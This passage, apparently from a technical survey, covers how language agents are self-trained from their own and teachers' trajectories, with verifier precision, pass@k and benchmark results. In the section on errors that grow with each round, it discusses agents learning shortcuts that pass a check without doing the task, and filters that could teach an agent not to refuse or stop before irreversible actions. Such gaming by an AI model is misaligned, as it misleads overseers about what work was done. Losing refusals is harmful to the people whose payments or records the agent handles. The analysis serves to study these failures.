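A3T's composed steps pair a randomly chosen action with a thought that GPT-3.5 wrote afterwards to match it. This may be harmless when the action was good, since AgentBank's students benefited from reasons that GPT-3.5 had written for known solutions. But the environment scores only the whole trajectory, so the WebShop example also trains the student on justifications for opening the same product twice. Yang and colleagues did not train a version without the inserted reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contribute. The practice could also make the student's thoughts a less reliable guide to why it acts, because it trained partly on explanations of random choices.

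Relabelling goals has a similar fault. AgentHER changes the goal but keeps the trajectory, so the agent's thoughts and final answer may still address the old request, as they do in one of Ding's examples. The agent was asked to list which of the user's open issues on a GitLab project had not been updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered for those with recent updates, got eight, and answered that there were eight open issues and none were stale. The other three were presumably the ones the user wanted.

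The new goal asked for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted the example on the grounds that the trajectory had returned all 11 issues. But the final answer mentioned only eight and gave no labels or dates, so a student trained on this example learns to give an incomplete answer. Such errors seem to be uncommon. Human raters judged 97.1% of 137 accepted WebArena examples valid, compared with 94.1% of 169 when GPT-4o mini was the only judge, though these samples are too small to show that the second judge helped.

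Better filters can remove some bad examples. Su and colleagues discard trajectories with detours, including one in which the first six actions were unnecessary. For robots, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the labelling model make a constrained judgment instead of writing a free description, which leaves it less room to invent details. Murty and colleagues go further by having the model choose a new action for each page in the trajectory to suit the new goal, but this step doesn't check whether the new actions would work in sequence.

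A stricter check is to give the agent the new goal and run it again, so that the goal comes before the actions. But the agent may fail the new task too. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025), which reruns relabelled tasks, notes that the second attempt may not follow the first. In a small comparison by Murty and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini generating the data, student models scored 7.2% on WebArena after learning from the relabelled explorations and 6.0% after learning from new attempts at the same goals. Exploration may reach results that the model can't yet produce on request.

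A model can also learn from a failed trajectory without an invented goal or reason. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, had a critic model mark the wrong steps in failed coding trajectories. They masked those steps in the loss but left them in the text, so that the student could learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for discarding the failed trajectories. The method needs a critic that can recognise wrong steps, and a model that keeps failing a task may not be able to act as its own critic.

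## Selecting trajectories and repeating the training

Once a model has made some successful attempts, the developer can fine-tune it on them, have the updated model try again, and repeat. The result depends partly on how well the verifier separates successes from failures.

### Imitating successes as a policy gradient

Rejection fine-tuning looks like plain imitation, but its first step is also a step of reinforcement learning. Let p(τ) be the probability that the model's attempt at a task produces trajectory τ, and let R(τ) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The model's success rate on the task is

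s = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

A policy gradient method changes the parameters in the direction that raises s fastest. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, that direction is

∇s = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

Rejection fine-tuning draws its examples only from the successes, among which τ has probability p(τ)R(τ)/s, and raises their log-probability. Its first step therefore follows

Σ [p(τ) R(τ) / s] ∇log p(τ) = ∇s / s

This is the policy gradient divided by the success rate. Observations drop out of both expressions because their probabilities depend on the environment, not the model's parameters, which fits the usual practice of masking them.

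Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out the connection in *STaR*, where they trained a model on its own correct reasoning. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) worked out what happens after the first step, when the model has changed but the data still come from its old version. Further training moves the model towards a fixed target in which each old trajectory's probability is multiplied by R/s, where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s is the old model's success rate. If s is 20%, every success becomes five times as likely and every failure's probability falls to zero. A trajectory the old model never produced stays at zero, so it can become more likely only indirectly, through what the model learns from other trajectories and tasks.

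The same rule applies to single actions. Training multiplies an action's probability by the success rate after that action and divides it by the average success rate. Suppose the model takes a certain action in 1% of attempts and always succeeds afterwards, while its other actions lead to success 10% of the time. If nothing else changes, repeated rounds have this effect:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the action | Success rate |
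|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 91.9% |

The table assumes unlimited attempts. With only a few attempts, the action may never appear in the first round, and then the model cannot learn it from that round.

Russo also proves that the relative gain from changing one step equals the variance of the success rate across the model's actions, divided by the square of the average success rate. Progress is therefore slow when the actions have similar success rates. If a model chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, a round of training raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, because the filter keeps nearly as many examples of the worse action as of the better one.

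The number of successes kept per task also matters. A developer who keeps them all is raising the average success rate, and easy tasks supply most of the examples. Giving each task equal weight instead raises the average of log s, as *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows. An improvement from 5% to 10% then counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. With M attempts per task, and no update for tasks without a success, the weight on ∇s is

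(1 − (1 − s)ᴹ) / s

With eight attempts, this is 6.7 for a task with a 5% success rate and 1.25 for one with an 80% rate.

### How many of the kept trajectories are correct?

So far, R has been the true result, but in practice a verifier supplies it and can be wrong. If the verifier accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, the share of kept trajectories that are real successes, called precision, is

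sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 10% of them succeed. A verifier that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures keeps 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Half the training data is then failed attempts, even though the verifier classifies 90% of attempts correctly. With the same verifier, successes would make up 90% of the training data if the model succeeded half the time, but only 8% if it succeeded 1% of the time. Weak models therefore need stricter verifiers. At the 10% success rate, a verifier that still accepts 90% of successes could accept only about 1% of failures if 90% of the training data is to be successes.

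Verifiers tend to be more reliable when they depend less on the model they check. From most to least reliable, a rough order is:

| Verifier | Main source of false passes |
|---|---|
| Executable tests and checks of the environment's final state, written by people | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| Reference answers from people | Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning |
| Tests or answers written by the student | Mistakes shared by the check and the attempt |
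| A stronger model that reads the trajectory | Convincing reports of work the agent didn't do |
| The student reading its own trajectory | The misunderstandings that caused the failure |

A careful judge can still outperform a test that checks only one database field. Additional checks can also make a verifier more reliable, as the failure cases in Code-as-Task do for programs the student writes.

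*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared language models as judges of answers to maths problems. Larger judges selected better answers from a given model, but answers from larger models were harder for a given judge to sort. When models rated solutions from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Requiring a solution to pass two kinds of self-check often helped. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using both checks raised the accuracy of the kept solutions by 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the better check alone.

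### ReST meets ReAct: two rounds without reference answers

In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2023) built an early self-training loop for agents. Google's PaLM 2-L answered questions with a search tool, and an instruction-tuned version of the same model ranked candidate steps, so the loop needed no reference answers. The team used 2,000 questions to collect 2,000 trajectories for the first round of training and 8,000 for the second.

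The agent's score on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each need two linked facts, rose from 70.3% to 74.0% after one round of training and 76.1% after two. The total gain is about seven questions, and the second round used four times as much data, so the result doesn't show how much repetition itself contributed. Having people filter the data from a pilot run did not improve the results.

### A web agent that filtered its own attempts

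In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) tried self-training on harder tasks. Qwen-1.5-72B attempted each of WebArena's 812 tasks once. A script then discarded attempts in which the model wrote that the task was impossible or that it could not continue, gave an empty or negative answer, produced an invalid action, or caused an error on the website.

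Of the 58 trajectories that remained, 25 were correct, a precision of 43%. The filter removed 96% of the failures, but the model failed so often that the remaining 4% still outnumbered the successes. The team then trained the model on a balanced sample of at most 232 first, middle and last steps from these trajectories.

They also had Qwen invent tasks for other websites, such as subscribing to the writing tool Grammarly. The model wrote the goal, a plan, the contents of one page and the action to take there. Nobody ran these actions, so the model's idea of the website took the place of the real one. The results were:

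| Training data | Tasks solved (of 812) | Success rate | Types of task solved (of 136) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 7.14% | 21 |
| Own filtered attempts | 72 | 8.87% | 26 |
| Own attempts and invented tasks | 76 | 9.36% | 26 |
| Invented tasks only | 50 | 6.16% | 23 |
| Own attempts, second round | 68 | 8.37% | 23 |

The best mixture solved 18 more tasks, a relative improvement of 31% but only 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points if the two runs were independent, so chance could explain the gain. The model also trained on attempts at the test tasks, although without information about which attempts had succeeded.

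Invented tasks seem useful only alongside real attempts. The model trained on them alone wrote 3.9 times as many invalid actions as the one trained on its own attempts, and took 1.6 times as many steps. But it solved some types of task no other version could, such as copying a code repository to the user's account.

### Why the gains level off

A model that judges its own work can improve only while it is better at judging than at producing answers. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap:

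gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

They average the gap over all questions. If fine-tuning reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, the gap is the expected improvement from one round.

Patel and colleagues' filter raised the accuracy of the data from 7% to 43%, but the agent's score rose only a little. This may be partly because there was only one attempt per task, so the filter could choose which tasks to keep but could not pick the best of several attempts at the same task.

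Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question to measure the gap between a model's accuracy before and after it filters its own answers. The gap was zero or negative for most of the smallest models. On factual questions, it stayed below one percentage point even for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered 41% correctly, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing.

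With repeated training on school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for models with 7 billion parameters as for those with 72 billion. Some of the improvement in the first round came from learning the required answer format, which is a one-time gain.

An agent with a search tool can look up facts it doesn't know, so its limits may be less strict than those in the factual tests. But gains can level off even with external help. Zelikman and colleagues had a reference answer for every problem, and their loop still stopped when the model could solve no new training problems. Similarly, AutoAct's gains leveled off at about 200 trajectories, and A3T's ALFWorld scores barely changed in later rounds.

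A more recent agent also gained little from a second round of rejection fine-tuning. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) tested the agent in two modes, with 200 attempts in each. After the second round, the score of the version balanced across both modes rose from 68.5% to 74.5% in one mode and fell from 71.0% to 68.5% in the other. The uncertainty was about six points either way, so neither change is clear.

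### Loss of variety

Repeated training can also narrow the range of solutions that a model tries, partly because the samples are small. If 10% of a model's successes use an unusual method and the developer keeps five successes, there is a 59% chance that none of them uses it. In that case, the model trains only on the common method and becomes less likely to produce the unusual one in the next round. The R/s rule doesn't itself cause this narrowing, because it multiplies the probability of every success by the same amount.

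Researchers measure variety with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on one task from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 86% to 53% because the model is less likely to solve the second task even once.

Song and colleagues saw this pattern in their maths experiments, where repeated rounds raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. They suggest the model may have failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes similar losses in reinforcement learning to further training on problems the model can already solve. When the model trained only on problems it had not been seen to solve, pass@256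 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

Filtering can also change how often agents use their tools. *CacheRL* (2026) selected 673 trajectories with the help of scores from OpenAI's GPT-5. These averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data. A separate limit of five calls also shortened them, so quality filtering was not the only cause. A model trained on the selection alone used tools in 52% of cases, down from 83%. Its answers improved, and adding the original data kept that improvement while restoring variety.

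### New abilities or greater reliability?

If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@k at large k. Earlier studies of maths reasoning mostly found this pattern. Researchers disagree about whether it also holds for agents, and most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, not from rejection fine-tuning.

Several studies suggest that agents do gain abilities from training. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 HotpotQA problems and tested it on 100 questions that required two dependent searches. With a single attempt, the original model did slightly better than the trained one, at 36.3% against 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 questions and the original solved 77.

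The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The original model may also solve a question once in a few hundred attempts even if it failed that question 64 times. Zhai and colleagues describe the training as shifting probability towards strategies the model already had.

The experiment also included a model trained to imitate expert trajectories for the same 200 problems. It solved only 73 test questions with 64 attempts at each. It tried an average of 14.7 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the original model and 45.5 after reinforcement learning. The expert trajectories came from HotpotQA's annotations, so the result doesn't show that a model would lose as much variety by imitating its own successes.

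*KARL* (2026) reports a similar advantage for agents that search for knowledge. Each iteration of reinforcement learning raised the best score among k attempts for every value of k, and the agent solved some problems it had not solved before.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@k on four kinds of agent task, but only when the agent had enough turns. On programming tasks with up to ten turns, it raised Qwen3-4B's pass@8 from 48.3% to 59.0%. With a quarter of the turns, it lowered the score from 34.0% to 29.2%.

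The trained agent was mainly better at recovering from mistakes. In the same situations as the original model, it chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted an error, it completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the original. Varying the turn limit during training removed much of the weakness, and pass@8 was 38.1% at a quarter of the turns and 61.2% at the full limit.

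Other developers saw no sign of new abilities. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter maths agent that runs code. After a certain point, reinforcement learning brought only limited gains, and the developers suspect that their method can't reliably extend reasoning beyond what the model learned in pretraining. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities. In its test of Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 figures would fit a test of 30 problems, in which case the model solved one fewer problem after training.

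Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts the original model could in principle produce any solution. On a task that needs ten correct actions in a row, raising the success rate of each action from 10% to 50% increases the chance of completing the task from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand. Making each action more reliable can therefore turn a practically impossible task into a difficult one.

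Zhu and colleagues found some evidence for this on command-line tasks. The original model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own, but the trained model assigned complete successful trajectories a far higher probability than the original did. The comparison includes the wording of the agent's thoughts, so it doesn't measure how much easier it became to find any solution.

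The agent results therefore support the view that reinforcement learning can extend what an agent achieves in a realistic number of attempts, by combining steps the original model could already take. It is less certain that rejection fine-tuning does the same. The two methods share a first step, but rejection fine-tuning then keeps training on old data and usually ignores failures. In Patel and colleagues' first round, the agent gained nine types of task and lost four, which is too small a change to settle the question.

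### Errors that grow with each round

Russo proves that an exact update on true successes cannot lower the success rate. A decline must therefore come from a faulty check, too few attempts or imperfect training, and all three can occur together. *EvoCoT* (2025), a study of self-training on reasoning problems, found that Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly in the first round and declined in the next two. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a similar rise and collapse when a model continued reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks.

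Patel and colleagues measured how a weak filter performed over two rounds:

| Trajectories that passed the filter | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 58 | 131 |
| Correct | 25 | 33 |
| Wrong | 33 | 98 |
| Precision | 43% | 25% |

The second round had more than twice as much data, but three-quarters of it was wrong, and the agent solved four fewer tasks than after the first round. Some of the decline comes from how the team collected the data. When the new model's attempt at a task failed the filter, they used the original model's attempt if it had passed. At most 33 of the wrong trajectories could have come from the original model, so at least 65 came from the new one, about twice as many as in the first round. Training had apparently made the model better at producing failures that passed the filter.

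This can happen without any intention to cheat. In the earlier example, three rounds of training raised the use of a successful action from 1% to 91%. If that action were a shortcut that always passed the check without completing the task, its use would spread just as fast, and the measured success rate would rise with it. Russo shows that training makes an agent worse when the actions that tend to pass the check also tend to fail the real task. A developer can detect this by testing each new version with a check that wasn't used to select the data.

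Self-training could weaken safety behaviour in the same way. Patel and colleagues' filter discarded attempts in which the model declined to continue, although an agent that answers every WebArena task with "N/A" solves 38 of them. For an agent that handles payments or customer records, such a filter would also discard attempts in which the model refused a harmful request or stopped before an irreversible action, leaving only examples in which it carried on. Patel and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly an agent would learn not to stop.

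## Starting from a teacher and continuing from the model's own experience

A student model that almost never succeeds produces almost no trajectories worth training on. Many developers therefore begin with a limited set of expert trajectories from people or a stronger model, and switch to the student's own rollouts once it succeeds often enough. The student learns the action format and the basic routine from the expert trajectories. Even a student that already has some successes can benefit from them. In the Self-Challenging experiments, Llama-3.1-8B improved more from training on a larger model's successes than on its own.

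Imitating demonstrations first can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. In their work on early experience, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop. The untrained model solved none of the test tasks, and reinforcement learning alone raised that to 0.8%. After imitating 1,571 human shopping sessions, the model solved 47.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 80.5%. But Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.8% to 64.8% through reinforcement learning without demonstrations, compared with 84.4% with them.

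### AgentGym: 6,130 expert trajectories and four rounds of practice

*AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gave 14 environments a common interface and proposed a two-stage training method, AgentEvol. A revised version, *AGENTGYM* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2025), renamed the method AgentSTaR and reported results for a single Llama-2-7B model trained on 11 of the environments.

The first stage used 6,130 expert trajectories. For 3,600 of them, people or a solver program had already supplied the right actions, and GPT-4-Turbo only added the thoughts. For the rest, crowdworkers and commercial models such as GPT-4-Turbo did the tasks, and the team kept the successful trajectories.

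In the second stage, the agent attempted each training task once per round, including tasks that had no expert trajectory. The team kept the attempts that earned a full reward, added the expert trajectories and fine-tuned on the mixture. To limit overfitting, they fine-tuned the initial agent in every round rather than the latest one.

Russo's guarantee, that exact training on true successes cannot lower the success rate, also follows from the lower bound behind AgentEvol. Let π be the agent's distribution over trajectories, s its success rate, and q any distribution that contains only successes. Then

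log s ≥ −KL(q ‖ π)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from q. If q consists of the agent's own successes in their natural proportions, the two sides are equal. Fine-tuning on those successes reduces the divergence, which raises the right-hand side, and log s can never be below it. Mixing in expert trajectories changes the target, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

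The team also collected 14,485 expert trajectories to see what additional imitation could achieve. In the table, BabyAI is a grid world where the agent follows instructions, and TextCraft is a game where it crafts items from recipes.

| Environment | 6,130 expert trajectories | 14,485 expert trajectories | 6,130, then own practice | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 15.5 |
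| ALFWorld | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 67.5 |
| BabyAI | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| TextCraft | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Film database | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 | 14.4 |
| Wordle | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| Weather service | 25.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 80.0 |
| Mean of all 11 | 35.5 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 62.7 |

The untrained model averaged 0.5, so the expert trajectories contributed 35 points and practice another 13. Practice raised the average exactly as much as 8,355 more expert trajectories did, but the gains differed by task. More expert data almost tripled the ScienceWorld score, while practice added 12 points there and nothing on Wordle or the weather service. The filter may explain some of this, because an agent that usually earns only partial credit in ScienceWorld rarely produces a trajectory with a full reward. The agent's jump on the film database,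 from solving one task to solving 12, is less dramatic than it looks because the test had only 20 tasks.

Practice also works less well for a weaker student. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored 33.0 after the first stage and 54.5 after practice, but 62.5 with the larger expert set.

Practice also costs money. If the agent attempted every available training task in all four rounds, it made about 74,000 attempts in place of 8,355 expert trajectories. Practice would then save money only if each attempt cost less than about a ninth as much as an expert trajectory. Using only a seed set of expert trajectories also leaves the legal position unchanged, because OpenAI's restrictions on competing models don't depend on how many GPT-4-Turbo trajectories a developer uses.

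### ETO: comparing failures with the expert's success

AgentEvol discards failed attempts, but *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) trained on them using exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). Llama-2-7B first imitated 1,938 expert trajectories for WebShop, 1,483 for ScienceWorld or 3,321 for ALFWorld. It then attempted each training task once, and a script compared its reward with the expert's. If the rewards differed, the two trajectories became a training pair.

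The team trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that widens the gap in likelihood between a better and a worse text. Let Δ be the change in a trajectory's log-probability since the start of the round. For a better trajectory w and a worse one l, the loss is

−log σ(β[Δ(w) − Δ(l)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant, here 0.1 or 0.5. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the success by 10 and that of the failure by 30. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13, even though the success has become less likely. A3T's objective has the same flaw. DPO limits the damage because its reward for a wider gap shrinks: doubling the gap from 20 to 40 lowers the loss only from 0.13 to 0.02.

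The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100. "New" tests contain variations that were absent from training.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Expert trajectories and own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
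| Expert trajectories, then ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Expert trajectories again account for most of the score. ETO added 4 to 12 points, while adding the student's own successes changed the scores by −0.8 to 4.2. The student already had an expert solution to each of these tasks, so it learned little from another success, but its failures showed where it still departed from the expert. AgentEvol's successes were probably more useful because many came from tasks without an expert trajectory. On ALFWorld, ETO solved 12 more tasks out of 140 and seven more out of 134, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

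### Early experience: learning from consequences without a reward

Both methods need the environment to score each attempt. Zhang and colleagues wanted a method for environments that give no score, such as most real websites. They start from expert steps, each pairing a state s (what the agent has seen so far) with the expert's action a\*. At each state, the student proposes several other actions, and a program runs them and records what happens next. The student then learns from these results in one of two ways.

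In implicit world modelling, it learns to predict the next state s′ from the state and the action:

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

On a flight-booking site, for example, the student might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. This loss covers the observations that the usual mask excludes. The student trains on it for one pass, with the expert's own actions included, then uses its remaining training steps for ordinary imitation.

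In self-reflection, the student sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's choice was better. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone:

L = −Σ log p(c, a\* | s)

Suppose a shopper wants a blue shirt for under $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the student tries a red one for $30. The explanation can be that the red shirt is over budget, and the same reasoning applies to other purchases.

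Zhang and colleagues tested three models in eight environments, with the same number of training steps for each method. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. In TravelPlanner, the agent has to plan itineraries that satisfy a list of constraints. BFCLv3 tests the use of software functions over several turns, and WebArena-Lite is a smaller version of WebArena.

| Environment | Untrained | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
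|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 3.1 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| tau-bench, retail | 6.0 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Search questions (F1) | 21.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Mean | 7.8 | 37.2 | 42.5 | 44.5 |

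Both methods beat imitation in all 48 comparisons, which covered every environment and model. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.6 points on search questions for the smallest model. World modelling helped most on WebShop, where pages respond predictably, and self-reflection helped most where the agent had to plan around constraints. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld, the 8B model reached 97.7% when reinforcement learning started from world modelling and 98.5% when it started from self-reflection, compared with 93.8% from imitation.

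The methods also reduced the need for expert data. On WebShop, early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations, or about 200 sessions, beat imitation of all 1,571. On ALFWorld, it needed half the demonstrations to beat imitation of the full set. But the methods require more interaction with the environment. The world-modelling data for ALFWorld included eight alternatives for each of the 21,031 expert steps, or about 168,000 extra actions. A program also has to return the environment to the same state before trying each alternative, which is easy in a text game but not on a live website after an order has gone through.

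Expert demonstrations also came from sources other than closed models. ALFWorld supplies optimal solutions, and people provided the demonstrations for WebShop. For tau-bench, a stronger Llama model made four attempts at each of 495 training tasks and solved 452 of them at least once.

The student benefits from seeing the results of its alternative actions. When it explained the expert's actions without trying any others, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. DPO, which treated the expert's action as better than the alternatives, reached 53.1% before training collapsed. Unlike ETO, this version had no rewards to confirm that the alternatives were worse. Self-reflection has the same weakness. An alternative may be as good as the expert's action, in which case the student learns an argument against a good action. Zhang and colleagues found that two to four alternatives worked best, partly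 because larger sets included more good actions.

Another group, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), got less favourable results in *Counterfactual Distillation*. They wrote their own version of the world-modelling method and followed it with reinforcement learning. Across two models and four environments, this combination beat reinforcement learning alone in three of eight comparisons and averaged about one point lower than reinforcement learning alone. They used model-generated interaction and seem to have left out the expert demonstrations, so this isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that learning to predict observations is a poor substitute for those demonstrations.

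### State2State and a comparison with distillation

*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares early experience with distillation and reinforcement learning in the same two environments. It also introduces a method that needs neither a teacher nor written tasks. A program takes random actions in the environment and saves the observations, each of which becomes a goal, such as "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1." The student starts from the same position and earns a reward of 1 if it produces exactly that observation. It trains on these goals by reinforcement learning before moving on to ordinary tasks.

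For distillation, Lei and colleagues collected 200 successful trajectories from Qwen-Plus, a closed Alibaba model. For early experience, they used the self-reflection version. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar tasks:

| Training | ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 75.2 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
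| State2State alone | 44.9 | 77.2 | 21.0 | 33.1 |
| Early experience | 72.0 | 71.2 | 41.0 | 43.6 |
| Distillation from Qwen-Plus | 66.1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.1 | 92.4 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| State2State, then reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 97.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 |

Early experience beat plain distillation in only one of the four columns, and it made the 8B model worse at ALFWorld. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' 48 wins. The student models differ, and 200 trajectories is a small set compared with the original. Qwen3 models had also learned to reason at length before this training, so short explanations of an expert's choice may have replaced better reasoning. Lei and colleagues also implemented this competing method themselves, and may have tuned it less than its inventors did.

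Reinforcement learning gave the best results, but it used far more attempts. With 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, 300 steps on ALFWorld come to 38,400 attempts. The State2State stage adds more, so its advantage over reinforcement learning alone comes partly from extra computation.

The teacher's 200 trajectories still helped when the student later learned from its own attempts. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B reached 55.5% with State2State followed by reinforcement learning. It reached 65.9% when it was first trained to imitate Qwen-Plus, although the State2State stage also ran for longer. But goals from Qwen-Plus's exploration led to a lower final score than goals from random actions (52.6% compared with 55.5%). Lei and colleagues think that Qwen-Plus kept to situations that resemble human tasks and so covered less of the environment.

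### On-policy distillation: the student acts and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation keeps the teacher throughout training but gives it a different job. The student attempts the task. The teacher then reads the finished trajectory and computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. The score of a token y is

log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y)

with both probabilities based on everything before it. If the student opens the wrong file with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have done so with probability 0.01, the score is −3.9, and training makes the choice less likely. If the teacher favours a token more than the student does, the score is positive. The average score over the student's own writing is −KL(student ‖ teacher), which reaches its maximum of zero only when the two models behave identically.

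Because the teacher scores every token, the student needs no verifier, and failed attempts are as usable as successful ones. The scores can still be misleading when the student reaches a situation that the teacher would never have entered and doesn't handle well.

The teacher uses less compute because it only reads each trajectory once and writes nothing. For SERA's average coding trajectory, it would process 32,000 tokens instead of 781,000. But the student now uses compute to act, and it has to keep producing new trajectories as it changes.

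This method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which usually rules out a closed teacher. It helps if the teacher and student come from the same model family, because the token-by-token comparison assumes that both split text into the same tokens.

### AREX: an open-weight pipeline with unnamed teachers

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used a mixed design for its open-weight AREX research agents (Lu, Li and colleagues, *AREX*, 2026). The larger agent started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token.

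People wrote templates for the tasks, and the pipeline filled them in from web pages, scientific papers and databases. The pipeline started with an answer, collected facts that together identified it, and rewrote those facts as indirect clues. Trial runs then removed questions that were too easy or that no run could solve.

The trajectories came from models that Lu and colleagues describe as strong teachers but don't name. The teachers used the same tools as the student. Filters removed trajectories with invalid tool calls, insufficient evidence for the answer, or low stated confidence. The student trained on this material first, then learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Outside models therefore did most of the acting and reasoning in the first stage, and because they are unnamed, nobody downstream can check whose terms of use applied.

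Part of that first stage focused on a few decisive steps, such as finding key evidence or abandoning a wrong lead. After ordinary training on whole trajectories, the average loss was 0.23 on routine steps and 0.28 to 0.30 on decisive ones. Lu and colleagues then trained the model on the decisive steps alone, with the preceding text as context. Using random steps instead lowered the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 82.5% to 74.1%. The choice of training steps thus mattered more than the team's changes to reinforcement learning, which added 3.1 points over a standard algorithm.

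In a side experiment, the team tested whether the student could replace its teachers as a source of training data. They trained one copy of the base model on the original browsing trajectories, and it scored 52.3% on BrowseComp. An intermediate agent that had already learned to browse attempted the same problems again, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on its accepted attempts scored 57.1%.

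Lu and colleagues suggest that the new trajectories may have helped because they were closer to what the base model would do, or because they had more consistent searches and cleaner reasoning, but they didn't separate these causes. The experiment used fewer tools and a simpler recipe than the final system, so its scores aren't comparable with the 82.5%, and the gain might disappear in the full recipe. They also warn that training a model on its own trajectories can amplify its biases, and they left the method out of the final agent. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to pay for teacher trajectories only once, though the intermediate agent had learned to browse from the original trajectories, so they still influenced the new ones.

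### Is the teacher a ceiling?

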